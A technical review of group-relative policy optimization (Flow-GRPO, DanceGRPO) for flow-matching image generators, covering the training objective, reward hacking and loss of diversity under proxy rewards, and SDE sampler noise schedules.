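# Diversity and reward hacking in group-relative policy optimization of flow-matching image generators

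## Flow-matching image generators, GRPO, and the two ways training fails

Flow-matching models are image generators that turn random noise into a picture by following a velocity field learned from examples. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX both work this way. Since May 2025, researchers have fine-tuned such models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The model makes several images for one prompt, a scoring program rates each of them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the higher-rated ones. The scores generally rise, but the qualities they are meant to measure do not always improve, and the trained model may also produce much the same picture from every random seed. The literature has grown quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) puts it at more than 200 papers.

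### From noise to image

Recent models of this kind mostly use rectified flow, which Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, introduced as a way of carrying samples from one distribution to another along paths that are as straight as possible. Training needs an image x_0 (in practice a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into pixels) and a sample x_1 of Gaussian noise of the same size. Blending them gives a noisy image:

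x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

The timestep t is 0 at the clean image and 1 at pure noise, though some papers number time the other way. As t grows, x_t moves along a straight line with the constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network v_θ receives x_t, t and the prompt c, and training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the squared error

‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

averaged over images, noise samples and timesteps. This is ordinary regression. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation-free, because training never has to run the generator from end to end.

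For example, if a pixel's value in the image is 0.8 and the noise draw is −0.4, the blend at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Going back from t = 0.25 to t = 0 at that velocity adds 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which recovers 0.8.

A generator has no x_0 to aim at, of course. Many pairs of image and noise pass through the same x_t, and under squared error the best the network can do is to predict the average of their velocities. Near pure noise that average is vague, so the sampler moves in small steps and evaluates the network afresh at each one. It starts from noise at t = 1 and repeats

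x_s = x_t + (s − t)·v_θ(x_t, t, c), with s a little smaller than t,

until it reaches t = 0. The early steps, near pure noise, mostly settle the layout of the picture, and the late steps mostly settle its detail. Mathematically the procedure solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), hence the name ODE sampler. Chance enters only through the starting noise. Given the same noise and the same prompt, the model returns the same image.

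### Denoising as a chain of decisions

A reward such as how well a picture matches its prompt is defined only for a finished image. The standard way to handle this in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which an agent passes through a series of states, takes an action in each, and collects rewards along the way. For an image generator, the state consists of the prompt c, the timestep t and the current noisy image x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_s. The policy, which gives each action its probability, is p_θ(x_s | x_t, c). The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the finished image's score, R(x_0, c).

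With the problem in this form, a policy gradient can train the model by raising the log-probability of steps that led to good images and lowering that of steps that led to bad ones. The scoring program can be a black box because the method uses only its output, not its derivative. The method also needs a usable probability for each step, which takes a lot of compute to get from the ODE sampler because the sampler is deterministic. Both founding methods therefore add fresh random noise during sampling.

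*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for language models as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. GRPO replaces PPO's separately learned value model with the average reward of several answers to the same question. A year earlier, DPOK and DDPO had applied policy gradients to diffusion models, which are related to flow-matching models and predate them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO.

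### The GRPO objective

For each prompt the current model produces a group of G images with rewards R_1, …, R_G. The advantage of image i is its reward relative to the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the prompt is for a sign reading "STRAWBERRY", the reward is the share of the ten letters that are correct, and four images score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.8, the deviations from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3, and the standard deviation over the four is √0.035 ≈ 0.187. The advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The third image has two wrong letters, but its advantage is zero because its score equals the group mean, so training pushes the model neither toward it nor away from it. Scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.75 would give the same four advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so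 a group with nearly equal scores can produce as large an update as a group with very unequal ones.

Every step on the way to image i shares the advantage A_i, for want of any finer information. The model then maximizes

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/T) Σ_t ( min(ρ_it·A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A_i) − β·KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) ) ]

where T is the number of steps and E averages over prompts and groups. The importance ratio ρ_it is the probability of the sampled step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and drifts as the parameters change, which lets one batch of expensive images serve for several updates.

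Clipping limits the drift. We use δ = 0.2 here only for illustration (most papers write this quantity as ε). For the first image above, whose advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes once the ratio passes 1.2, because the minimum then equals the constant 1.2 × 1.07. For the fourth image, it vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8. The gradient still corrects a ratio that has moved in the wrong direction. If the first image has become less likely, for example, the gradient pushes its likelihood back up, however far it has fallen.

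The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the steps of the model in training with those of the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Setting β to zero removes this penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Two groups brought this objective to flow-matching models in May 2025, and each claims to have been first. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in groups of 24 images, with 10 sampling steps per image during training and the usual 40 at test time. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92% on rendering text and from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. GPT-4o scores 84% on GenEval. Some of the improvement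 clearly generalizes, since a model trained on prompts for two, three or four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance Seed and the University of Hong Kong, covers a wider range of models: Stable Diffusion 1.4 (a diffusion model), FLUX.1-dev, and the video generators HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V. Its headline improvement of "up to 181%" is the relative rise in HunyuanVideo's motion-quality score, from 1.37 to 3.85. This percentage is not very meaningful because the learned score has an arbitrary zero. The more informative result for still images is FLUX's rise from 0.304 to 0.372 on the preference score it trained on. Xue and colleagues left out the KL term by default because it made little difference in their experiments, whereas Liu and colleagues regard it as their main protection against reward hacking.

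Five rewards recur in these papers and their successors:

- PickScore is a model fitted to people's choices between two images for the same prompt. It gives one number for prompt match and visual quality together.
- HPS-v2.1, the Human Preference Score, is also a model fitted to human ratings, and Xue and colleagues use it as their measure of visual appeal.
- CLIP score is the similarity between prompt and image according to CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text.
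- GenEval runs an object detector over the image and checks number, colour and position by rule. As a training reward it gives partial credit, so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four earn 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
- Text-rendering accuracy, or OCR accuracy after the optical character recognition that reads the image, is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the text, with a floor at zero.

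### Reward hacking and loss of diversity

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, which training maximizes in place of what people want from the pictures. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a proxy as hackable if some model that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference model did. The paper illustrates this with a Flow-GRPO run on the text-rendering reward, using a prompt for a storefront bearing a given word. The trained model produces noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds, but the reward doesn't penalize these flaws because it scores only the letters.

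Training can also fail through loss of diversity, in which images for the same prompt grow more alike across random seeds. This can happen even while every individual picture improves. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and all six quality scores they measured, including PickScore, rose. They also generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and compared them using DINO, a vision network whose features capture what a picture shows. The average distance between images fell from 0.70 to 0.54, and the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images, fell from 5.14 to 2.82. The experiment shows a large loss of diversity with no visible reward hacking, although several of the six scores come from models of human preference much like PickScore and would not reveal a flaw those models share.

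Conversely, reward hacking can in principle occur without a loss of diversity. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, the HPS score rose as reported above, but the CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376 and GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561, and the images took on an unnatural look that the paper describes as "oily". This is reward hacking, but it does not require the images to converge, since many different compositions can share an oily finish. None of the scores in the comparison measures variety across seeds, so whether the images did converge is unknown. A measured case of hacking with diversity intact would be stronger evidence that the two failures are separate.

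The Flow-GRPO experiments suggest that which failure appears depends a good deal on the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without the KL term, accuracy again reached 95%, but DeQA, a separate image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. When they trained on PickScore without it, DeQA rose slightly to 4.16 and the other quality measures also rose, but different seeds gave nearly identical images in a single style. They base that last observation on sample images rather than a diversity score.

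Liu and colleagues nonetheless call the collapse in the PickScore run a form of reward hacking, since they define hacking as a rise in reward at the cost of image quality or diversity. This definition is reasonable in one respect, because a person who asks for ten pictures usually wants ten different ones, and a reward that doesn't measure variety is an incomplete proxy for that preference. But the definition groups together failures with different causes. All five rewards above score one image at a time. Even if one of them always ranked pairs of pictures as people would, a model that produced the best picture for each prompt every time would earn the highest possible average reward without exploiting any scoring error. A better reward model would prevent hacking but not this loss of diversity. The formal definition that He and colleagues adopt also allows diversity to collapse without hacking,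 because its true reward is an average over single images too, although their abstract lists the collapse of diversity among the symptoms of hacking.

Other authors distinguish the two failures. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls it "semantic collapse" when the content of images becomes unrecognizable and "diversity collapse" when images become alike, and measures them separately. From here on, this report uses "reward hacking" in the narrower sense, where the proxy reward rises while what it stands for gets worse in the individual image. Loss of diversity means that images for the same prompt become more alike. Reward hacking can be visible in a single image, but loss of diversity is visible only when several are compared.

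## Choosing a reward and recognising when it is being exploited

The flaws in a trained model's images depend largely on what the proxy reward does not measure. Researchers use four kinds of reward: models of human preference, measures of text-image similarity, rule-based detectors, and judgements by vision-language models (language models that also accept images).

### What models exploit in each kind of reward

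Training an image generator on a preference model can exaggerate whatever features raise the score. *NormGuard* (2026), a paper on restraining reinforcement learning in flow-matching models, lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the results of optimizing PickScore or HPS. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS, their sample images grew brighter and more detailed over 300 iterations. They illustrate the "oily" look with the prompt "A photo of cup" and show that training on HPS and CLIP score together gives a more natural picture. Their evidence for the oiliness is a set of side-by-side images, since they don't measure it.

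Reward hacking can change the content of pictures as well as their finish. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) proposes a reward model built from a diffusion model and uses it with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. By step 780, the trained generator was adding people the prompt did not mention and drifting toward an animated style. *E-GRPO* (2026), which concentrates training on the most random sampling steps, reports that the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod" produced human faces or humanoid shapes. Because the two projects used different rewards, the shared problem may come from human preference data that favours pictures of people, but neither paper tests this.

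There is much less evidence about text-image similarity as the only reward. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on CLIP score alone and raised that score from 0.363 to 0.421, but they give no other scores for that run and do not describe its pictures. CLIP compares the picture and the prompt after summarizing each as a single vector. A model would probably exploit this by including the right things, even if their number, arrangement or finish is wrong.

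Rule-based detectors can be accurate about the one thing they check, but they ignore the rest of the image. The blurred storefronts that Flow-GRPO produced under the text-rendering reward are one example. In the baseline runs that *GRPO-Guard* (2025) tracks, text also fills a growing share of the image until the surrounding scene loses its richness and no longer matches the prompt. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used the object detector Grounding DINO as a reward in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and their model learned to produce plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. This makes sense because a detector can easily find an object that stands alone. However, they trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, so applying their findings to flow-matching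 models is an inference.

A vision-language model can judge anything that a written instruction can describe, but its judgement may still be coarse. Hong and colleagues also trained on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt, and the resulting scenes were as simple as those from the detector. A finer score is possible if the reward uses the judge's probabilities instead of its answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, have their judge rate each picture from 1 to 5 and take the expected rating:

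R(x, c) = Σ_s s·p(s | x, c), for s = 1, …, 5

If the judge puts probability 0.1 on a 3, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, the reward is 4.2. Pictures that would all have scored 4 now get slightly different scores. This helps if the differences are meaningful, but dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies meaningless ones. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an illusory advantage and avoids it by comparing pictures in pairs. Xu and colleagues use the untrained model to generate a group of images for each prompt, then discard prompts for which the gap between the best and worst scores is too small. Their stated reason is efficiency, but the filter also removes many of the groups in which GRPO would amplify noise, at least early in training.

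Xu and colleagues also compared a judge trained on people's absolute ratings of single images with one trained on their choices between two images. The generator trained with the ratings-based judge produced finer texture and fewer artifacts, which they credit to the richer information in absolute ratings. Their annotation instructions suggest another explanation. Annotators giving absolute ratings scored the absence of artifacts, including unnatural smoothing and repeated texture, as part of a separate dimension, while those choosing between images weighed prompt match first, then structural distortion, then texture and appeal. The judge trained on ratings may have penalized artifacts more because its training data covered them more directly. The published comparison consists of sample images, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

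### The DanceGRPO results on FLUX and Stable Diffusion

DanceGRPO is a useful case because Xue and colleagues trained two quite different models on the same rewards and scored each on measures not used to train it. In the table below, Pick-a-Pic is a preference score fitted to a separate set of human choices. All runs used the same evaluation prompts.

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | Pick-a-Pic | GenEval |
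|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, untrained | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPS and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

Training FLUX on HPS alone lowered its GenEval score by about 15%. When CLIP score was added to the reward, FLUX kept 57% of the HPS gain and its GenEval score finished slightly above its starting value. Neither reward included GenEval, so this rise is better evidence of improvement than the rise in CLIP score, which the model was trained to produce.

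Stable Diffusion v1.4's GenEval score instead rose by 0.100 with HPS as the only reward, almost exactly as much as FLUX's fell, and adding CLIP score as a second reward did not change it further. Xue and colleagues do not explain the contrast. The reason may be that a weak model often fails to draw recognisable objects, so drawing them better raises both HPS and GenEval, while a strong model already draws them and has to change its style to gain more reward.

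The results of Hong and colleagues follow the same pattern. They evaluated two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o. In the 1-billion-parameter version, training on HPS raised prompt consistency from 0.242 to 0.296 and realism from 0.355 to 0.452. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475. This evidence covers only two pairs of models, and FLUX differs from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in more than strength. Still, a test on a small model may not show the damage that a reward would do to a large one.

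The table also gives a reason to distrust a score once a model has trained on it. After training on HPS, Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 0.365 on it, well above untrained FLUX at 0.304. But it still scores lower than FLUX on Pick-a-Pic (0.217 against 0.224) and GenEval (0.521 against 0.659). It seems more likely that HPS is no longer a fair comparison of the two models than that people would now prefer Stable Diffusion's pictures.

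A second preference model does not reliably reveal reward hacking. FLUX's Pick-a-Pic score rose most in the run that lowered its GenEval and CLIP scores, presumably because the two preference models share some biases. *Learning What to Trust* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for FLUX trained on HPSv2 with the team's own implementation of DanceGRPO. HPSv2 rose from 0.240 to 0.256, while PickScore fell from 0.227 to 0.224 and ImageReward, another preference model, fell from 1.148 to 1.061. This run was the baseline for a rival method, so the team had little incentive to tune it well. A fall in a held-out preference score is therefore a warning sign, but a rise is only weak evidence that the reward is not being exploited.

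Xue and colleagues provide only sample images to show how much outputs vary across seeds. In the caption, they note that different seeds tend to give similar pictures after training, without linking this to a particular reward.

### Whether reward models notice malformed pictures

Hong and colleagues tracked a range of scores while training Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved those rewards but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetic quality and image quality (DeQA). DeQA also fell in Flow-GRPO's GenEval run without a KL term. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but reduced object accuracy and agreement with the prompt. PickScore and two scores from vision-language models showed no consistent upward trend under any reward, so monitoring only those three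 would have shown little improvement and might have missed the specific declines.

The plot of the HPS run stops at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. This collapse may not be reward hacking in the strict sense, because a model that exploits a reward keeps its score on that reward high. A fall in every score would suggest that training had broken down.

Every reward also left structural artifacts in the pictures, among them distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected pairs of images for the same prompt, one with artifacts and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. A tie counted as half a success, so a reward that guessed at random would get about 0.50. There were 202 pairs, and the results for the most relevant reward models were:

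| Reward model | Artifact-free image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With this many pairs, random guessing would often land 0.03 or 0.04 away from 0.50, so HPS shows no real ability to recognise these artifacts. Aesthetic Score does worse than chance. Grounding DINO's accuracy is close to that of HPS, but it gives both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs and ranks 46 of the other 59 correctly. When two images tie on the reward, GRPO's update favours neither, so artifacts are not penalised, but when the malformed image scores higher, the update makes images like it more likely.

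ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy, uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrites the question repeatedly, using about 200 labelled images, until the answers separate good pictures from malformed ones as well as possible. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberately surreal elements. In describing the test, Hong and colleagues do not state whether the 202 pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question. If they overlapped, 0.80 is probably too high.

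The training results do not depend on that test. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS in the 7-billion-parameter model, realism on WISE rose from 0.475 to 0.661, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582. They attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour, which is plausible given how HPS alone affects colour. However, GPT-4o judged both realism and aesthetics, and one vision-language model may miss the same flaws as another. The same comparison on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, with people as judges, would be helpful.

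Combining rewards is the usual remedy for the weaknesses of any single one, but it can suppress only flaws that at least one of the rewards penalizes. Since rewards come on different scales, Xue and colleagues calculate an advantage for each reward separately and add the results. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above its group's mean on HPS but 1 below on CLIP score gets 0.5, so a glossy picture that doesn't match the prompt gets a much lower advantage than it would under HPS alone. This was enough to preserve the GenEval score on FLUX. *E-GRPO* also adds CLIP score, to counter the oversaturated colours that HPS produces, but the faces still appeared in its jellyfish pictures. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more moderate improvements, yet the images were still oversaturated and contained artifacts. This may be because, in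 the pair test, HPS was no better than chance on artifacts and Grounding DINO usually didn't separate the two images.

### Long runs and released models

Most published runs on FLUX are short. The samples from DanceGRPO end at iteration 300, and *MixGRPO* (2025), which restricts random sampling to a moving window of steps, also trains FLUX for at most 300 iterations. The unrequested people and animated style in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* come from late in a longer run. Batch sizes, learning rates and rewards differ between these projects, so there is no general number of steps at which hacking begins. But a paper with a short run may report no hacking because training stopped before it became visible. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that a KL term and a modified form of clipping delayed the onset of hacking, not that they prevented it.

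Companies that release image models have more reason than academic groups to care about how a model behaves outside the reward, and a few describe a GRPO stage in their technical reports. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), most of the original Qwen-Image's reinforcement learning used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images, because DPO is easier to run at a large scale. GRPO was used only for small, fine-grained refinement. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger role for GRPO. The model's developers used MixGRPO with proprietary reward models for style, composition, lighting and the reduction of distortions, then applied two further training methods to improve realism and clarity. Because the reward models are private, outsiders cannot run a test like Hong and colleagues' on them.

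In Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues report that training on all 40 sampling steps per image led to "rapid reward hacking", with visible degradation within a few iterations. They switched to a subset made up mainly of early steps, close to pure noise, and say this slowed the exploitation of the reward. They do not show the degraded images or identify which of the rewards the model was exploiting.

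Their other failure involved classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. When they left guidance out of both sampling and training, rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost the ability to imitate particular styles and draw celebrities. Their system rewards prompt match, aesthetics and portraits, but has no separate reward for either ability. When they used guidance in both, training became unstable and the images eventually turned incoherent. They settled on using guidance in sampling but not in training.

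The rewards include some protection against the trade-off seen with FLUX in DanceGRPO. If a picture lacks a requested object or shows the wrong number of objects, the prompt-match judge caps its score, however well it does on other criteria. The weights of the three rewards also vary with the type of prompt, to keep portraits and typography, for example, from converging on one dominant style. Xu and colleagues do not report a run without these measures, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

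Their account of training gives no rule for when to stop. The main evidence that the finished model is better comes from an arena in which users vote between anonymous images from competing models. The model's Elo rating for text-to-image generation, which is calculated from wins and losses, rose from 1115 to 1193. Human votes are more convincing than another automatic score, but the finished model is a distilled combination of two trained models, so the improvement comes from the whole procedure and not from GRPO alone. An arena vote also compares only one picture from each model, so a model that gave nearly the same good picture for every seed could win as often as a more varied one.

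## Making the sampler random and setting the noise scale

GRPO needs a sampler that produces varied images for the same prompt and gives each step a usable probability. Liu and colleagues explain in the Flow-GRPO paper that the usual ODE sampler does both poorly.

The ODE sampler maps each noisy image to exactly one next image. Even a small update to the model would change that next image slightly, so the recorded step would have probability zero under the updated model. Calculating how the sampler concentrates or spreads out probability as it runs requires the divergence of the velocity field, which is the sum, over every coordinate of the image, of how fast that coordinate's velocity changes with its value. Stable Diffusion 3.5's compressed code for a 512 × 512 image has 65,536 coordinates, and even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation.

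Liu and colleagues consider the lack of exploration more important. An ODE sampler produces only one continuation from each noisy image, so training cannot compare it with others that might have scored higher. Different starting noises still lead to different images, but DanceGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise, so with an ODE sampler all the images in a group would be identical.

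Both methods therefore sample with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the rest of the step to compensate.

### An SDE with the same distribution at every timestep

The network learned to predict velocities from noisy images with a particular distribution at each timestep. If fresh noise changed that distribution, the network would receive inputs unlike those it trained on. The adjustment therefore has to keep the distribution at every timestep the same as under the ODE sampler.

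Let p be the probability density of noisy images at timestep t, and let τ = 1 − t be the time since sampling began. The ODE sampler moves images with velocity −v, which changes the density according to

∂p/∂τ = ∇·(v p)

Now suppose that images move with some other velocity f and also receive random noise of strength σ. The Fokker-Planck equation gives the change in density:

∂p/∂τ = −∇·(f p) + ½σ²∇²p

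The last term describes the noise spreading the images out, much as heat spreads. Since ∇p = p∇log p, it equals ∇·(½σ² p∇log p). The two equations then agree if

f = −v + ½σ²∇log p

The vector ∇log p, called the score, points toward noisy images that are more common. The noise pushes images apart and the score term pulls them back, and these effects cancel for any σ, including one that changes with t. Liu and colleagues reach the same result less directly, by deriving a process that runs from image to noise and then reversing it.

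The score does not require a second network. For a known image x_0, the noisy image x_t is Gaussian with mean (1 − t)·x_0 and standard deviation t, so its score is −x_1/t. Averaging over all the images that could have led to x_t gives −x̂_1/t, where x̂_1 is the expected noise. The velocity supplies this directly, along with the expected clean image:

x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v and x̂_0 = x_t − t·v

To take a step from t to a smaller timestep s, let Δ = t − s and let z be a new draw of Gaussian noise. The sampler then computes

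x_s = x_t − [v + (σ_t²/2t)·x̂_1]·Δ + σ_t·√Δ·z

This is the Euler-Maruyama method, the simplest way to turn an SDE into separate steps. Papers differ on the sign of the step. Liu and colleagues write the update as a move from t to t + Δt and add the bracket instead of subtracting it. Because t falls during sampling, their Δt is negative where it multiplies the bracket, but the square root is taken of its absolute value. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, use a positive step, as here.

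For example, take a pixel with x_t = 0.5 at t = 0.25 and a velocity of −1.2. The expected noise is 0.5 + 0.75 × (−1.2) = −0.4. In a step of 0.1, the ODE sampler moves the pixel to 0.62. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the SDE sampler moves it to 0.633 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The step now has a simple probability. Given x_t, the next image x_s is Gaussian around a mean μ_θ that the network determines, so

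log p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) = −‖x_s − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²Δ) + constant

The constant is the same before and after an update, so it cancels in the importance ratio. Computing the rest takes one network evaluation.

### Two noise schedules

The derivation does not specify σ_t, and the two founding methods set it differently. Flow-GRPO uses σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7 over its 10 training steps. DanceGRPO keeps the noise constant at σ_t = ε = 0.3 and takes 25 steps on FLUX.

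If the steps are equal in size, the noise added in one Flow-GRPO step has a standard deviation of 0.66 at t = 0.9, 0.22 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.1. In DanceGRPO it is 0.3 × √0.04 = 0.06 at every step. Noise of 0.06 makes little difference to the layout at t = 0.9, where the image is nearly all noise, but it is easily visible in the last step, which should end with a clean image.

Flow-GRPO's formula makes σ_t infinite at t = 1, where the sampler starts, because the denominator 1 − t is zero. An implementation therefore has to substitute a finite value for the first step. One simple option is to use the second timestep in the denominator. With ten equal steps, this gives σ = 0.7 × √(1/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and fresh noise of 0.70.

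Liu and colleagues do not say why they chose this schedule, but Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, derive the same shape from an argument about the network's errors. They measure progress by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, (1 − t)²/t², which rises as the picture emerges. Over a short step, the three parts of the SDE change it by these amounts:

- The velocity raises it by 2Δ/(t(1 − t)).
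- The score term raises it by σ_t²Δ/t².
- The fresh noise lowers it by σ_t²Δ/t².

The second and third cancel, so the noise scale does not affect net progress. But the score term adds extra denoising, which the fresh noise then undoes, and errors in the network's prediction have a larger effect as this extra denoising increases. The ratio of extra denoising to normal progress is σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t). Keeping it constant across timesteps gives σ_t = η·√(t/(1 − t)), which is Flow-GRPO's schedule with η in place of a. With η = √2, it is also the schedule that the fine-tuning method Adjoint Matching uses to make the finished image independent of its starting noise.

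For Flow-GRPO, the ratio is 0.7²/2 ≈ 0.25 at every timestep. For DanceGRPO, it is 0.005 at t = 0.9, 0.045 at t = 0.5 and 0.41 at t = 0.1. Zou and colleagues conclude that constant noise is too weak early on, where it hardly varies the layout, and too strong near the end, where it damages fine detail. In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DanceGRPO's sampler had the lowest final training rewards, and with 30 steps per image its training became unstable after about 600 iterations.

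Xue and colleagues, however, tried other noise schedules on FLUX, including one from an early diffusion model, and found no statistically significant difference in image quality. The disagreement may come from the models or the number of steps. Zou and colleagues also tested their schedule separately, keeping the same rule for taking steps, and found that replacing constant noise with it raised PickScore by 0.49. But the constant version used η = 0.7 and the other used η = 1.5, so the amount of noise changed as well as its timing. They also trained each version only once.

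### How much noise works best

Liu and colleagues varied the noise scale a while training on the text-rendering reward. The reward rose slowly at a = 0.1 and faster at 0.7, but raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit. With still more noise, image quality fell so far that the reward was zero and training failed. This makes sense for a reward with a floor at zero, because if no image in a group has legible text, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

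Wang and Yu ran a similar test on text rendering and also found that Flow-GRPO performed best at 0.7, but at 0.1 it did not converge properly. In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues found that lowering ε on FLUX made performance significantly worse, while values above 0.3 sometimes gave noisy images after training.

That last result is odd, because Xue and colleagues use the ODE sampler, which adds no noise, for evaluation and for their sample images. Training must therefore have changed the model itself. They do not investigate the cause, but the model may have learned to compensate for surplus noise during training, and the same compensation may leave artifacts when the surplus is absent.

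### Why large steps leave extra noise

The noise and the score term cancel exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. In a real sampler, the score term acts on the noise present at the start of each step, so it doesn't counteract the noise added during that step until the next one.

Wang and Yu calculate the size of the error by assuming that the network predicts the clean image and the noise exactly. The update then becomes

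x_s = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + (s − σ_t²Δ/2t)·x̂_1 + σ_t·√Δ·z

The clean image has the correct weight, 1 − s. The old and fresh noise are independent, so their variances add, and the total noise level is

√(s² + σ_t²Δ²/t + (σ_t²Δ/2t)²)

This should equal s, but it is larger whenever σ_t is above zero. In one Flow-GRPO step of 0.1 from t = 0.5, the score term reduces the old noise from 0.400 to 0.351, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.221, so the combined noise is 0.415 instead of 0.400. The last step, from t = 0.1, leaves noise of 0.079 in an image that should have none.

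Errors during sampling give the network mismatched inputs, such as a timestep of 0.4 with an image whose noise level is 0.415. Its original training did not include this combination, so the velocity it predicts may be wrong. The error in the last step goes directly into the finished image, which the reward model scores.

Smaller steps help Flow-GRPO a great deal. With 40 equal steps, the last one leaves noise of only 0.019. Liu and colleagues' sample images are consistent with this. With 40 steps, the SDE sampler's images look the same as the ODE sampler's, while 10 or 5 steps cause colour drift and blurred detail. DanceGRPO benefits less from smaller steps. By the same calculation, its last step leaves noise of 0.075 with 25 steps, and at least ε²/2 = 0.045 with any number of steps, because the score term divides by t, which is tiny at the end.

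### Coefficients-preserving sampling

Wang and Yu's solution is to swap some of the old noise for fresh noise without changing the total. They adapt the idea from DDIM, a sampler for diffusion models, and call it coefficients-preserving sampling, or Flow-CPS:

x_s = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + s·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂_1 + s·sin(ηπ/2)·z

The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total noise level is exactly s. The setting η runs from 0, which gives the ODE sampler, to 1, which replaces all the old noise at every step. In the last step, s is 0, so no noise remains.

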